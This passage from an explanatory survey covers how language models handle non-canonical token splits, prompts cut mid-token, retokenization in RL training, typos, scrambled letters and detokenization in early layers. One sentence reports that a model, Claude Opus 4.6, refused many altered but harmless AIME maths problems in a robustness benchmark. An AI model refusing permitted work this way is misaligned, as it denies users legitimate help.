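3. A base model continues the text in the style it finds, misspellings included, while an instruct model has learned to reply in fluent prose whatever the request looks like.

They tested the first two premises on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 common English words. In Word Repeat, the test of the first premise, the model sees a word split into single letters and has to repeat it, correcting any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruct model 92.0%. In principle a model could pass by copying the letters one at a time without recognising the word. But in the copying test by Jain and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B predicted the canonical tokens of a passage it had seen only in re-split form, so together the two tests support the first premise well.

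The second test, Identifying Misspellings, pairs a correctly spelled word split into single-letter tokens with a misspelled version in canonical tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme". After ten solved examples, the model has to pick the misspelled one. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruct model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the premise that models treat the split word as misspelled, because both options would then qualify and the model could only guess.

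However, a model that cannot do the task at all would also guess. Zheng and colleagues report no score for pairs in which both words have their canonical tokens, so it is unclear whether Llama could pick out "farme" even next to an ordinary "farmer". The instruct model's score is also not quite at chance. If each of the 500 words gave one question, guessing would score between 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 out of 20 such tests. The instruct model may therefore be able to distinguish a split from a real misspelling, but only poorly.

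Neither test addresses the third premise. The fine-tuning experiments fit it, but they also fit the idea that base models imitate the split rather than the supposed misspellings. After a long run of single-letter tokens, a base model may keep producing single letters and make errors because pretraining gave it little practice in writing whole words that way. The published scores describe the text of the base models' answers, not the tokens they used, so they don't show which explanation is right. A comparison with canonically tokenized requests full of real typos would help.

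So the two tests don't establish the whole explanation. But the distinction between understanding a split word and continuing the text depends only on the first premise and the garbled answers, and Zheng and colleagues found both in the base version of Llama 3.1.

### When a prompt ends inside a token

Instruct models write almost entirely in canonical tokens, even when the request isn't. Both base and instruct models have trouble continuing a prompt that ends partway through a token they would normally use.

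In the toy vocabulary of the first section, `_cat` is one token, while the unfinished text `_ca` becomes `[_c, a]`. To complete the word, a model would have to add `t`. But `t` never follows `[_c, a]` in the training data, because the tokenizer always turns `_cat` into `[_cat]`. The model therefore learns not to predict `t` after these two tokens, even though a human reader would expect it.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt "natural language processin" ends in the tokens `_process` and `in`, and the model gives the obvious next letter, g, a probability of only 0.002. The complete phrase is about 30 million times more probable in its canonical tokens, with "processing" as a single token, than with the word split as it is in this prompt.

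English speakers rarely notice the problem because tokens usually begin with a space and end with the word. A prompt that ends in a complete word therefore also ends at a token edge, though one that ends in a space does not. Chat services also make the problem less noticeable by putting a marker between the request and the answer. But in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, with most tokenizers, more than half of the boundaries that follow punctuation marks fall inside longer tokens.

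To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a text and supplied the beginning of the repetition. They cut it off either after a word or punctuation mark that ends inside a token, or at the token boundary before that point. In one Chinese sentence, the cut came after "is", but Qwen has a single token for "is a". The model skipped "a" and continued with the noun. The table shows the percentage of correct continuations for Qwen3-32B, and the last columns show the results with two remedies for cuts inside a token.

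| Text | Cut at token edge | Cut inside token | With token healing | With ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9 | 15.4 | 99.1 | 100 |
| German | 89.5 | 16.4 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Code | 88.5 | 5.1 | 94.1 | 100 |

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and has the model continue from there, requiring the new text to begin with the removed text. It fails when one token is the wrong amount to remove. ByteSampler samples from all valid token sequences that cover the prompt, including those whose last token extends past its end. This requires about one extra run of the model per prompt.

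Larger models did no better at continuing from a partial token, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more exactly how the tokenizer splits text, so they give g a lower probability of coming next. However, among the Qwen3 models that Ghosh and Jyothi tested, larger ones were somewhat better at reading unusual splits.

### The probability of a text is a sum

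A language model gives probabilities to token sequences. Since several sequences can spell the same text, the probability that the model will produce a text *x* is the sum over all its tokenizations:

P(x) = Σ p(t), over all t in T(x),

where p(t) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in t, each given the tokens before it. For `_cat` in the toy vocabulary, the sum has six terms.

People usually score a text by the probability of its canonical token sequence alone. Vieira and colleagues point out that these scores can add up to less than 1 over all possible texts, because the model gives some probability to non-canonical sequences. The missing probability is tiny for most text, but Geh and colleagues found exceptions. The canonical tokens of "Hypnopaturist", `[Hyp, nop, atu, rist]`, account for only 0.04% of the word's probability, while `[Hyp, no, patu, rist]` accounts for 99.5%.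 Scoring only the canonical tokens underestimates the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500.

Unfinished words produce a similar error. Xu and colleagues report that after "natural language", Llama assigns "processing" a probability of 0.788 but assigns the tokens of "processin" only 0.0000135. Any text that continues with "processing" also continues with "processin", so the shorter string must be at least as likely.

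Geh and colleagues use a problem called 3-SAT to prove that finding the likeliest tokenization is NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The proof represents each variable by a stretch of text that can be tokenized in different ways, so choosing a tokenization sets the variables. A language model's probability for a token may depend on all earlier tokens, so one can define a model that gives a high probability only to tokenizations that meet every condition. Any fast method for finding the likeliest tokenization would then also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no fast method for 3-SAT is known. Adding up the probabilities of all tokenizations corresponds to counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

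If each token's probability depended only on the token before it, a calculation much like the table for `_cat` in the first section would find the best split efficiently. The proof also covers every possible language model, including ones built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that typical text is hard for a trained model.

Geh and colleagues therefore searched directly for a split more likely than the canonical one. Their program built splits piece by piece and abandoned any that became less likely than the canonical split. On progressively longer pieces of an English sentence, it always returned the canonical split within its one-hour limit, but the search time grew exponentially with text length. They also estimated the total probability of all splits from random samples and usually found it very close to the probability of the canonical split alone. Even so, giving some weight to non-canonical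 splits of the answer options improved the accuracy of three small models on multiple-choice questions.

A long generated text may not be canonical throughout, even though the canonical form dominates for most given texts. If a model had a 0.1% chance of departing from the canonical form at each token, about 12% of its 128-token outputs would contain a departure.

### Allowing only canonical output

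Vieira and colleagues describe ways to prevent such departures. The cleanest is to keep the model's probabilities for canonical sequences, set all others to zero, and rescale:

g(t) = p(t) / Z if t is canonical, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the probability that the original model produces a canonical sequence. This leaves the ratio between any two canonical sequences unchanged. Vieira and colleagues prove that it brings the model closer to the true distribution of tokenized text by exactly −log₂ Z bits, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). With Z = 0.5 the gain is one bit per text, and with Z = 1 there is nothing to gain.

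One can sample from g by generating complete texts and discarding the non-canonical ones, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. This is too slow when Z is small. A faster method excludes any token at each step that would make the sequence non-canonical, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. This method can distort the probabilities because it doesn't look ahead.

Suppose a model writes `[_cat]` with probability 0.9 and otherwise starts with `[_c, a]`. After `[_c, a]`, it adds `t` with probability 0.9 or stops with probability 0.1. The table compares the two methods.

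| Sequence | Original model | Rescaling whole texts | Rescaling each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[_cat]` | 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.90 |
| `[_c, a, t]` (not canonical) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| `[_c, a]` | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.10 |

In the original model, `[_cat]` is 90 times as likely as `[_c, a]`. Rescaling whole texts keeps that ratio, but rescaling each step reduces it to 9, because all the probability of the forbidden `t` goes to stopping early. Vieira and colleagues reduced such errors by using more computation to look ahead. They also built the restriction into a model's architecture and fine-tuned the model with it. Both approaches improved the probabilities of unseen text for several models and datasets.

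Restricting a model to canonical tokens solves neither of the earlier problems. A misspelled word also has a canonical tokenization, so a base model could still write "haviin". When a prompt ends inside a token, the step-by-step restriction makes the problem worse, because after `[_c, a]` it rules out `t` completely, while an ordinary model would still give it a small probability.

### When training re-encodes a model's own output

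Non-canonical output also causes a mismatch in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the tokens of good answers more likely. If the training system stores only an answer's text and tokenizes it again, the update may apply to tokens the model never produced. For example, a model might write "HAVING" as `H` and `AVING`, but the tokenizer would split it into `HAV` and `ING`.

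vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from October 2025 about widely used software for running models, gave the problem its name. It is most relevant to agents, which call a model many times and use tools in between. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that a model's earlier answer can come back in the next prompt with different token boundaries. Other processing along the way may change the text itself, such as its spacing or the format of a tool call. The usual remedy is to store the original token numbers. *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026) describe training systems that do this, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends never re-encoding tokens after decoding them.

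These reports explain the problem but don't measure its harm. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded about 2,000 answers from each of four models in three settings. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to 5.2% of answers to school maths problems came back with different tokens. In every other setting the share was at most 0.39%. The share of all tokens that changed never exceeded 0.08%. Most changes merged pieces that the model had produced separately.

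Training updates still depend on how the text is split into tokens. When Dong and Qin split one random token in each answer to an addition problem, about one token in 25, the update changed 0.556 times as much as it did when they swapped in a different batch of answers. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they wouldn't fully average out if that pattern lasted through training.

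Giving the update a different weight doesn't generally correct the mismatch. Dong and Qin prove this for a simplified model that writes one of four strings, "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb". Suppose training makes "ab" more likely. If each string is a single token, the update lowers the scores of the other three in proportion to their probabilities, which changes the ratio of "ba" to "bb" unless the two were equally likely. If each letter is a token, that ratio depends only on what follows a first "b", so training on "ab" doesn't change it. No choice of weights makes the two updates agree, except one that results in no update at all. The proof doesn't directly apply to neural networks, where all predictions share the same parameters.

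It is still unclear whether the mismatch lowers a trained model's accuracy. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on identical answers to maths problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens did better in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval, from −1.2 to 3.8, includes zero. Their planned analysis did show a loss from splitting (2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6), but it excluded two pairs in which the model with the original tokens had done badly, which favours the original tokens. The experiment also altered over 100 times the share of tokens that ordinary re-encoding did.

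## Misspelled and scrambled text

People typing into an ordinary chat window can't choose how their text is split into tokens. But when they mistype a word, the model receives an unusual sequence of tokens that also misspells the word.

### What a typo does to the tokens

Researchers usually sort typing errors into four operations. The table applies each one to "young".

| Operation | What happens | Result |
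|---|---|---|
| Substitution | a wrong letter replaces the right one | yoing |
| Deletion | a letter is missing | yong |
| Insertion | an extra letter appears | youneg |
| Transposition | two neighbouring letters change places | yougn |

Someone who types "yoing" for "young" has hit i instead of u, the key next to it on an English keyboard. Most real substitutions involve a neighbouring key, so tests that aim for realistic errors swap letters only with their neighbours on the keyboard.

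In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", a single token that becomes two, `you` and `neg`, when misspelled as "youneg".

The typo splits the word, so the model has to combine two pieces, as with any unusual split. It also misleads the model, because the e doesn't belong there and `you` is a common word with an unrelated meaning. The model then has to infer what the writer meant.

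To measure the two harms separately, one could give a model the same questions in three versions:

- the correct word in its usual token, `young`
- the correct word split into as many tokens as the misspelling, `y` and `oung`
- the misspelling, `you` and `neg`

Any accuracy lost when `young` is split into `y`, `oung` would come from fragmentation alone. Any further loss with `you`, `neg` would come from the wrong letters.

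Tsuji and colleagues created all three versions and used them to find neurons that respond to typos and not just to splitting, but their accuracy table compares only clean and misspelled text. No published study appears to have compared accuracy across all three.

Results from separate studies suggest that wrong letters do more damage per word than unusual token splits. Ghosh and Jyothi found that randomly re-splitting the whole prompt lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B by 9.9%. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one typo for every ten words lowered the same two models' scores by 5.7% and 3.7% in a multilingual test. Random re-splitting breaks up most words, while these typos affect at most one in ten. The comparison is rough because the tasks and languages differ, and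 the loss may not grow in proportion to the number of damaged words.

Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Bengali nearly into single characters, so a typo can hardly split a Bengali word any further. Yet with one typo per ten words, the Qwen3 models lost 17.5% of their score in Bengali, the largest drop for any language and model family in that test. Most of this loss probably comes from the wrong letters rather than from extra splitting.

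### How much typos cost

Research on noisy spelling is older than chatbots. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes a machine translation system, proposed by Belinkov and Bisk in 2018, that represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors. The average doesn't depend on letter order, so swapping two letters doesn't change the word's representation. For large language models, Tsuji and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Chai and colleagues that larger models tolerate typos better.

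Their own English test supports this. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that a model solved without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, 93% for the 9-billion and 95% for the 27-billion.

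Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, adds typos by imitating a person typing on the usual keyboard for each language. It alters long words more often, never changes the first letter, replaces letters only with those on neighbouring keys, and swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. It also doesn't change numbers, whether digits or words, since that could change the correct answer to a maths problem. On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, but only 4.8 of 15 sentences with random typos. MulTypo did better in all 12 languages except Arabic.

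The next table shows how much of their score the instruct models lost with one typo per ten words, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Size clearly helps in the Gemma and OLMo families, but the smallest and largest Qwen models lose the same share.

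Instruction training raises scores without making models clearly better at handling typos. On the school maths problems in MGSM, the scores of Gemma's instruct models fell from about 48 to about 33 with four typos per ten words. Zhao and colleagues report that instruct models often lost at least as many points as base models, though they started with higher scores and so had more points to lose. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between clean and misspelled text stayed nearly the same.

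### Which tasks suffer most

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt performance most on tasks that need reasoning, such as MGSM, and least on XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This conclusion has the same problem as the comparisons of re-split text, because a model can get some XNLI answers right by guessing.

They also published exact scores for one model, Gemma-3-4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. The last column below counts only the points above what guessing would score, which is a third of the questions on XNLI and a quarter on both Belebele (a reading test) and MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU).

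| Task | One typo per ten words | Seven per ten | Loss | Loss above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 43.2 | 23% | 56% |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 61.9 | 19% | 29% |
| MMMLU | 43.4 | 31.3 | 28% | 66% |
| MGSM | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% | 28% |

After the correction, maths is one of the two tasks where performance drops least. This result comes from only one small model, but it shows that apparent robustness on XNLI may largely come from guessing.

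The results also depend on how the typos are made. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with random typos and with real edits from Wikipedia's history. At seven errors per ten words, Gemma's MGSM score was 38.8 with MulTypo, 16.4 with the Wikipedia edits and 12.0 with random typos. Across the five tasks and three error rates, MulTypo was the mildest of the three methods in 12 of 15 cases. The main results may therefore understate the harm of real typing errors. But some of the Wikipedia edits go beyond typos and replace a word with one of a different meaning. And if the random method doesn't protect numbers, some of its maths problems no longer have the original answer.

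### Differences between languages

The percentages below are again losses with one typo per ten words. A negative number means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
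| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages. That is true for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English. Gemma's English score rose with typos, which can't be a real benefit, so differences of a few percentage points are probably noise. The languages were also tested on different sets of benchmarks, which makes their losses harder to compare. OLMo's small loss in Bengali means little because its average score there was only about 20 without typos.

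Hindi is the most consistent case, with losses of 9% to 10% in all three families. Russian is more puzzling because it has plenty of training text, yet typos in Russian hurt Gemma and OLMo more than typos in any other language in the table. In translation, Gemma did better with typos when translating from English than into it. When it translates from English, the typos are in the English text, and English is probably the language it handles best.

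### Errors made by Japanese input software

A single typing error can do more damage in Japanese than in English. People usually type the sound of a word in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor (IME) converts it into Japanese script. For example, "sanka" becomes the two characters for "participation". If the typist swaps the last two letters, "sanak" becomes two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

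In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They simulated five kinds of error in the questions and left the answer options unchanged. Each kind of error affected about a tenth of the characters or words it could apply to.

| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
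|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9 |
| Two keys swapped | "sanka" typed as "sanak" | 56.2 |
| Wrong key | "noseru" typed as "nosetu" | 54.2 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "oxidation" for "participation", both "sanka" | 60.5 |
| English typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" as a mixture of Japanese and Latin letters | 60.9 |
| Wide characters | "AI" as "ＡＩ" | 61.0 |

All 11 models did worse with swapped keys and with wrong keys, while the other three errors made almost no difference on average. This may be because keying errors that produce nonsense both change the tokens and give false information, while either effect alone seems to do little harm. For example, a wrong word with the same sound gives false information but is still a real word, and wide characters change the tokens without changing the information.

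However, the three harmless errors could affect only part of the text. One replaces words with same-sounding ones from a prepared list, and the other two apply only to Latin letters and digits. On a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the model Swallow-8B scored 93.8 both without errors and with each of these three, which suggests that they changed little in many of the questions. The model may also not have needed the damaged word. In one question about a game console, "currently" became "original sin", but the question also gave the year.

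Both keying errors lowered accuracy much more on the everyday-knowledge questions than on JMMLU, a Japanese test of school and university subjects. Average accuracy on the everyday questions fell from 84.7 to 73.8 with swapped keys and 73.0 with wrong keys. On JMMLU, it fell from 56.3 to 53.8 and 52.1. Everyday questions tend to be short, and every question got at least one error, so the errors may have damaged a larger share of their content.

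### Typos and reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This could help with typos, because the model can restate the question with correct spelling and work from that version. But misreading one word can also introduce an error that carries through a long calculation. Mibayashi and Ohshima cite a 2024 study by Gan and colleagues in which a small number of typos, chosen to disrupt reasoning, substantially reduced performance.

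Three of the 11 models in the Japanese study are reasoning models, namely OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of it with further training in Japanese. There is little sign that reasoning made these models better or worse at handling typos. Their scores fell by 6.0 points on average with swapped keys, compared with 4.3 for the other eight models, and by 8.4 points with wrong keys, compared with about 6. But they also started with higher scores. Counting only points above guessing, the reasoning models lost 12% with swapped keys and 17% with wrong keys, while the others lost 14% and 20%.

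An average can hide large differences between tests. The version trained with reinforcement learning barely changed on JMMLU, from 78.9 to 77.3 with swapped keys and 79.7 with wrong keys. On the everyday-knowledge questions, it fell from 93.8 to 73.4 and 68.0, respectively. The 1,024-token limit on reasoning and answer combined may have contributed, since a model that uses many tokens to decipher a question could run out before it answers.

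Zhao and colleagues also tested harder maths problems. They gave three sizes of Qwen3 the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American competition for school students, in five languages. Accuracy fell in nearly every case as they added typos, though larger models were less affected. When typos were frequent, accuracy usually fell more in Bengali and Russian than in English, German and French.

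### Scrambled letters

Scrambling all of a word's inner letters changes it more than swapping two letters does, and leaves very few of its usual tokens intact. People can often still read the word if its first and last letters stay in place, though more slowly. An internet meme made this ability famous as "typoglycemia".

The best-known test of language models on scrambled text is Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They used sentences from news published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked the models to restore the original text. The recovery rate is the share of the errors that a model removed:

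recovery rate = 1 − (errors left after restoring) / (errors in the scrambled text),

where the number of errors is how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to get back the original. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models of that time. (The figures for text-davinci-003 are calculated from its published error counts.)

| Model | First and last letters fixed | First letter fixed | All letters scrambled |
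|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90% | 80% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 79% | 37% |

The three models performed fairly similarly when the first and last letters stayed in place. When every letter was scrambled, GPT-4 still removed nearly all the errors, including from text such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", which most people would find hard to read.

A good recovery rate could partly reflect skill at following an unusual instruction, so Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models could use scrambled text to answer questions. They compared accuracy with a scrambled passage to accuracy with the original passage and with one in which random letters replaced the real ones. The measure is

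(scrambled − random) / (original − random).

The score is 100% if scrambling does no harm and 0% if the scrambled passage is as useless as random letters. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with all letters scrambled, so it lost about an eighth of the passage's benefit, even though it restored sentences almost perfectly.

Results were similar on scrambled maths problems. When the letters of every word in the question were scrambled but numbers written as digits were left intact, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. The prompts included unscrambled solved examples. In one published answer, GPT-4 rewrote the problem in normal spelling before solving it.

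At the time, no open model came near these results. When all letters were scrambled and the prompt contained no solved examples, only the three OpenAI models brought the text closer to the original. Even Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, left at least as many errors as before. But part of the skill seems easy to teach. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on Wikipedia text in which they had swapped neighbouring letters in some words. When words kept their first and last letters, the model then restored scrambled sentences about as well as a copy fine-tuned on fully scrambled words. Ordinary typos in web text may therefore teach models some of the skill of reading much stranger spellings.

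By 2026, researchers had moved on to combining damaged text with difficult problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote AIME maths problems in 13 ways, one of which reverses the letters of every word. They tested eight models that reason before answering. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered problems. The five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did much worse, with accuracy falling by up to 54% on average across the 13 changes and by up to 100% on some of them.

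These results don't show the effect of reversed letters alone, because the average also covers changes such as writing the problem in a zigzag grid or mixing it with a second problem. The prompts also included an explanation of how each text had been altered and an instruction to decode it before solving the problem. In the restoration task, Cao and colleagues told their models only that the letters were scrambled. So the newer test measures a model's ability to follow a decoding rule and still reason well afterwards more than its ability to read damaged words unaided.

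### Word form or context

A model could recover a scrambled word from its letters, from the surrounding text or from both. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in three Llama instruct models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They scrambled from none to all of a word's inner letters, for example turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and replaced from none to all of the other words in the sentence with underscores.

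Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vector at the last token of a scrambled word and its vector for the same word written normally as a single token. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In the last layer, the similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing context made almost no difference, even for fully scrambled words. They conclude that models rely mainly on word form, whereas people use context when the form isn't enough.

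The similarity is related to the models' behaviour, because words with less similar vectors also led the models to predict less similar continuations. But the test gave context little chance to help. Attention only carries information forwards, so the words after the scrambled one couldn't affect the measured vector, though the model might still use them at a later position to work out what the word was. All the test words also had at least ten letters, and very few words that long share the same letters, so the letters of "relatinioshp", for example, can spell only one English word.

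Sperduti and Moreo measured how often scrambled letters could spell more than one word. Of the roughly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 differ from another word only in the order of their inner letters, as "form" and "from" do. If the first and last letters can move too, the number rises to 13,904, or 1.3%.

They conclude that such words are relatively rare, which is true of the vocabulary but not of running text. The 13,904 words include very common ones, such as "how", "who" and "with". On average, each of the 13,904 occurs 2,567 times, so together they make up about 36 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million words. When all the letters are scrambled, then, about a third of the words in ordinary English text have more than one possible reading. With the first and last letters fixed, the share is only about 2.5%,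 which helps explain why that kind of scrambling is much easier to read.

Context usually settles the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo removed each ambiguous word from its sentence and had BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, choose between the candidates. BERT picked the right word in 96.6% of cases with the first and last letters fixed and in 97.0% with all letters scrambled. Many choices were easy. For example, "with" competes only with the rare word "whit", and a rule that always chose the more common word might also do well. The rest of each sentence was also spelled normally, unlike in a fully scrambled text.

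The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Most long words can be identified from their letters alone, so removing their context does little harm. Context matters for short, common words, which Wang and colleagues left out of their test.

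## How early layers rebuild a word from its pieces

Unusual splits and typos both leave a model with several vectors for a single word. Detokenization is the process of combining them into a representation of the whole word. Models also need it for ordinary text, because the tokenizer splits any word that isn't in its vocabulary. The model can't form this representation at any position before the word's last piece.

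### Reading a word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words in the internal vectors of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They first tested whether those vectors differ between real words and nonwords. The real words had two to four tokens each. They made the nonwords by shuffling these tokens between words while keeping each one in a natural place, so that "ing" still came at the end.

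A simple classifier then compared the vector at the last piece with vectors from labeled words and nonwords. In the first few layers, it did little better than chance. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. With the vector at the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61%. The classifier was therefore probably not just detecting tokens that often occur together, because the earlier pieces of a real word often occur together too.

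Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They took single-token words, split each at random into two to five pieces, and gave the model the pieces with up to 100 tokens of the preceding text. At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry's input vector was closest to the vector at the last piece. They then repeated the test with typos instead of artificial splits.

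This method can't work for words that always take several tokens, because the vocabulary has no entry to compare them with. For these words, the researchers wrote a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and inserted the vector from the last piece in place of that word. The model succeeded if it wrote out all the original tokens.

| Word | Best layers | Success there | Success in at least one layer |
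|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split artificially | around 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | around 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that always takes several tokens | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The result in the last row is the most surprising, since the model had never received such a vector as input. But more than a fifth of these words could not be recovered from any layer. In the classification test, too, the real words that the classifier mistook for nonwords were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

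Typos were much harder than artificial splits, which fits the earlier evidence that wrong letters cause harm beyond the effect of splitting. But the two sets of words may have differed in number of pieces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong letters.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most words can be read from the vector at their last piece after 3 to 5 layers, though some need up to 15. The layer depends on how the word is read. Asking the model to repeat the word works best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, while the vocabulary entry closest to the vector is usually the right one only from about layer 8. A vector can apparently contain enough information for the model to name the word before the vector closely resembles the word's own input vector.

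### Measuring how well the model rebuilds a word

These methods show that the word is present but not which parts of the network put it there. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated that question with words that have both a single-token form and a split form. Their measure of success is canonicity, the same kind of cosine similarity that Wang and colleagues used for scrambled words:

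canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole),

where h_split is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, and h_whole is the residual stream for the same word as a single token. Both vectors come from the second-last layer, because the last one reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so this is Layer 30 in Llama-2-7B, and "Layer 1" below always means the second layer.

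For example, "poor" split into `po` and `or` has a canonicity of 0.91, while "error" split into `err` and `or` has only 0.48. The model's predictions also vary with canonicity. The most likely next token was the same as after the whole word in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, but in only 24% for the lowest fifth.

Canonicity uses the model's own vector for the whole word as the standard, so a model that understood a split word through a different vector would score too low. It also applies only to words that have a single-token form, which excludes many names, technical terms and rare words.

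### Pairs that separate attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find out which components do the rebuilding. They ran the model on two split words, first one that it rebuilds well and then one that it rebuilds poorly. They copied a single component's output from the first run into the second. If the first word appeared at the end of the second run, the copied output must have carried information needed to build it.

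The choice of pairs makes the results informative, because the two words always share one piece.

| Shared piece | Rebuilt well | Rebuilt poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Last | `po` + `or` (0.91) | `err` + `or` (0.48) |
| First | `fo` + `lder` (0.94) | `fo` + `od` (0.51) |

In the first pair, the last position starts with the same vector for `or` in both runs. The MLP at that position has no direct access to `po` or `err`, so any difference between the runs there must come through attention.

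In the second pair, attention reads the same `fo` in both runs, but the last piece differs. If attention delivers the same information both times, later components, including the MLP, must determine whether the model rebuilds the word correctly.

Attention may deliver different information, though, because the last piece affects how much weight it gives to `fo`. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared attention's output at Layer 1 within each pair. The similarity averaged 0.95, versus 0.74 for words with different first pieces.

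They report each result as the share of a gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed).

One version of the experiment on pairs with the same last piece measured similarity to the whole-word vector of the word that the model rebuilds well. This similarity was 0.44 in the failed run, 0.69 after copying the Layer 1 attention output and 0.91 in the successful run. Copying the output therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap between the failed and successful runs.

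| Output copied at Layer 1 | Same last piece | Same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% | 1% |
| MLP | under 28% | 53% |

Busigin and Pinter tested over 6,000 pairs with the same last piece and over 6,000 with the same first piece. When the last piece was the same, Layer 1 attention had the largest effect of any single component, and the MLP's largest effect was 28%, at Layer 2. When the first piece was the same, copying the attention output did almost nothing, and the Layer 1 MLP had the largest effect. They conclude that detokenization has two stages, in which attention first brings information about the earlier piece to the last position and the MLP then combines it with the piece already there.

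In a control test, copying the same component's output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the MLP. The patches also changed the model's predictions. After the attention patch, the most likely next token matched the one predicted after the whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5% but still below the 60.4% for successful splits.

Another control used pairs of ordinary words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The attention patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Busigin and Pinter take this as evidence that the effect is largely specific to rebuilding words. But changing "the" to "a" hardly changes what "cat" means. Phrases such as "hot dog", whose meaning depends on both words, would be a harder test.

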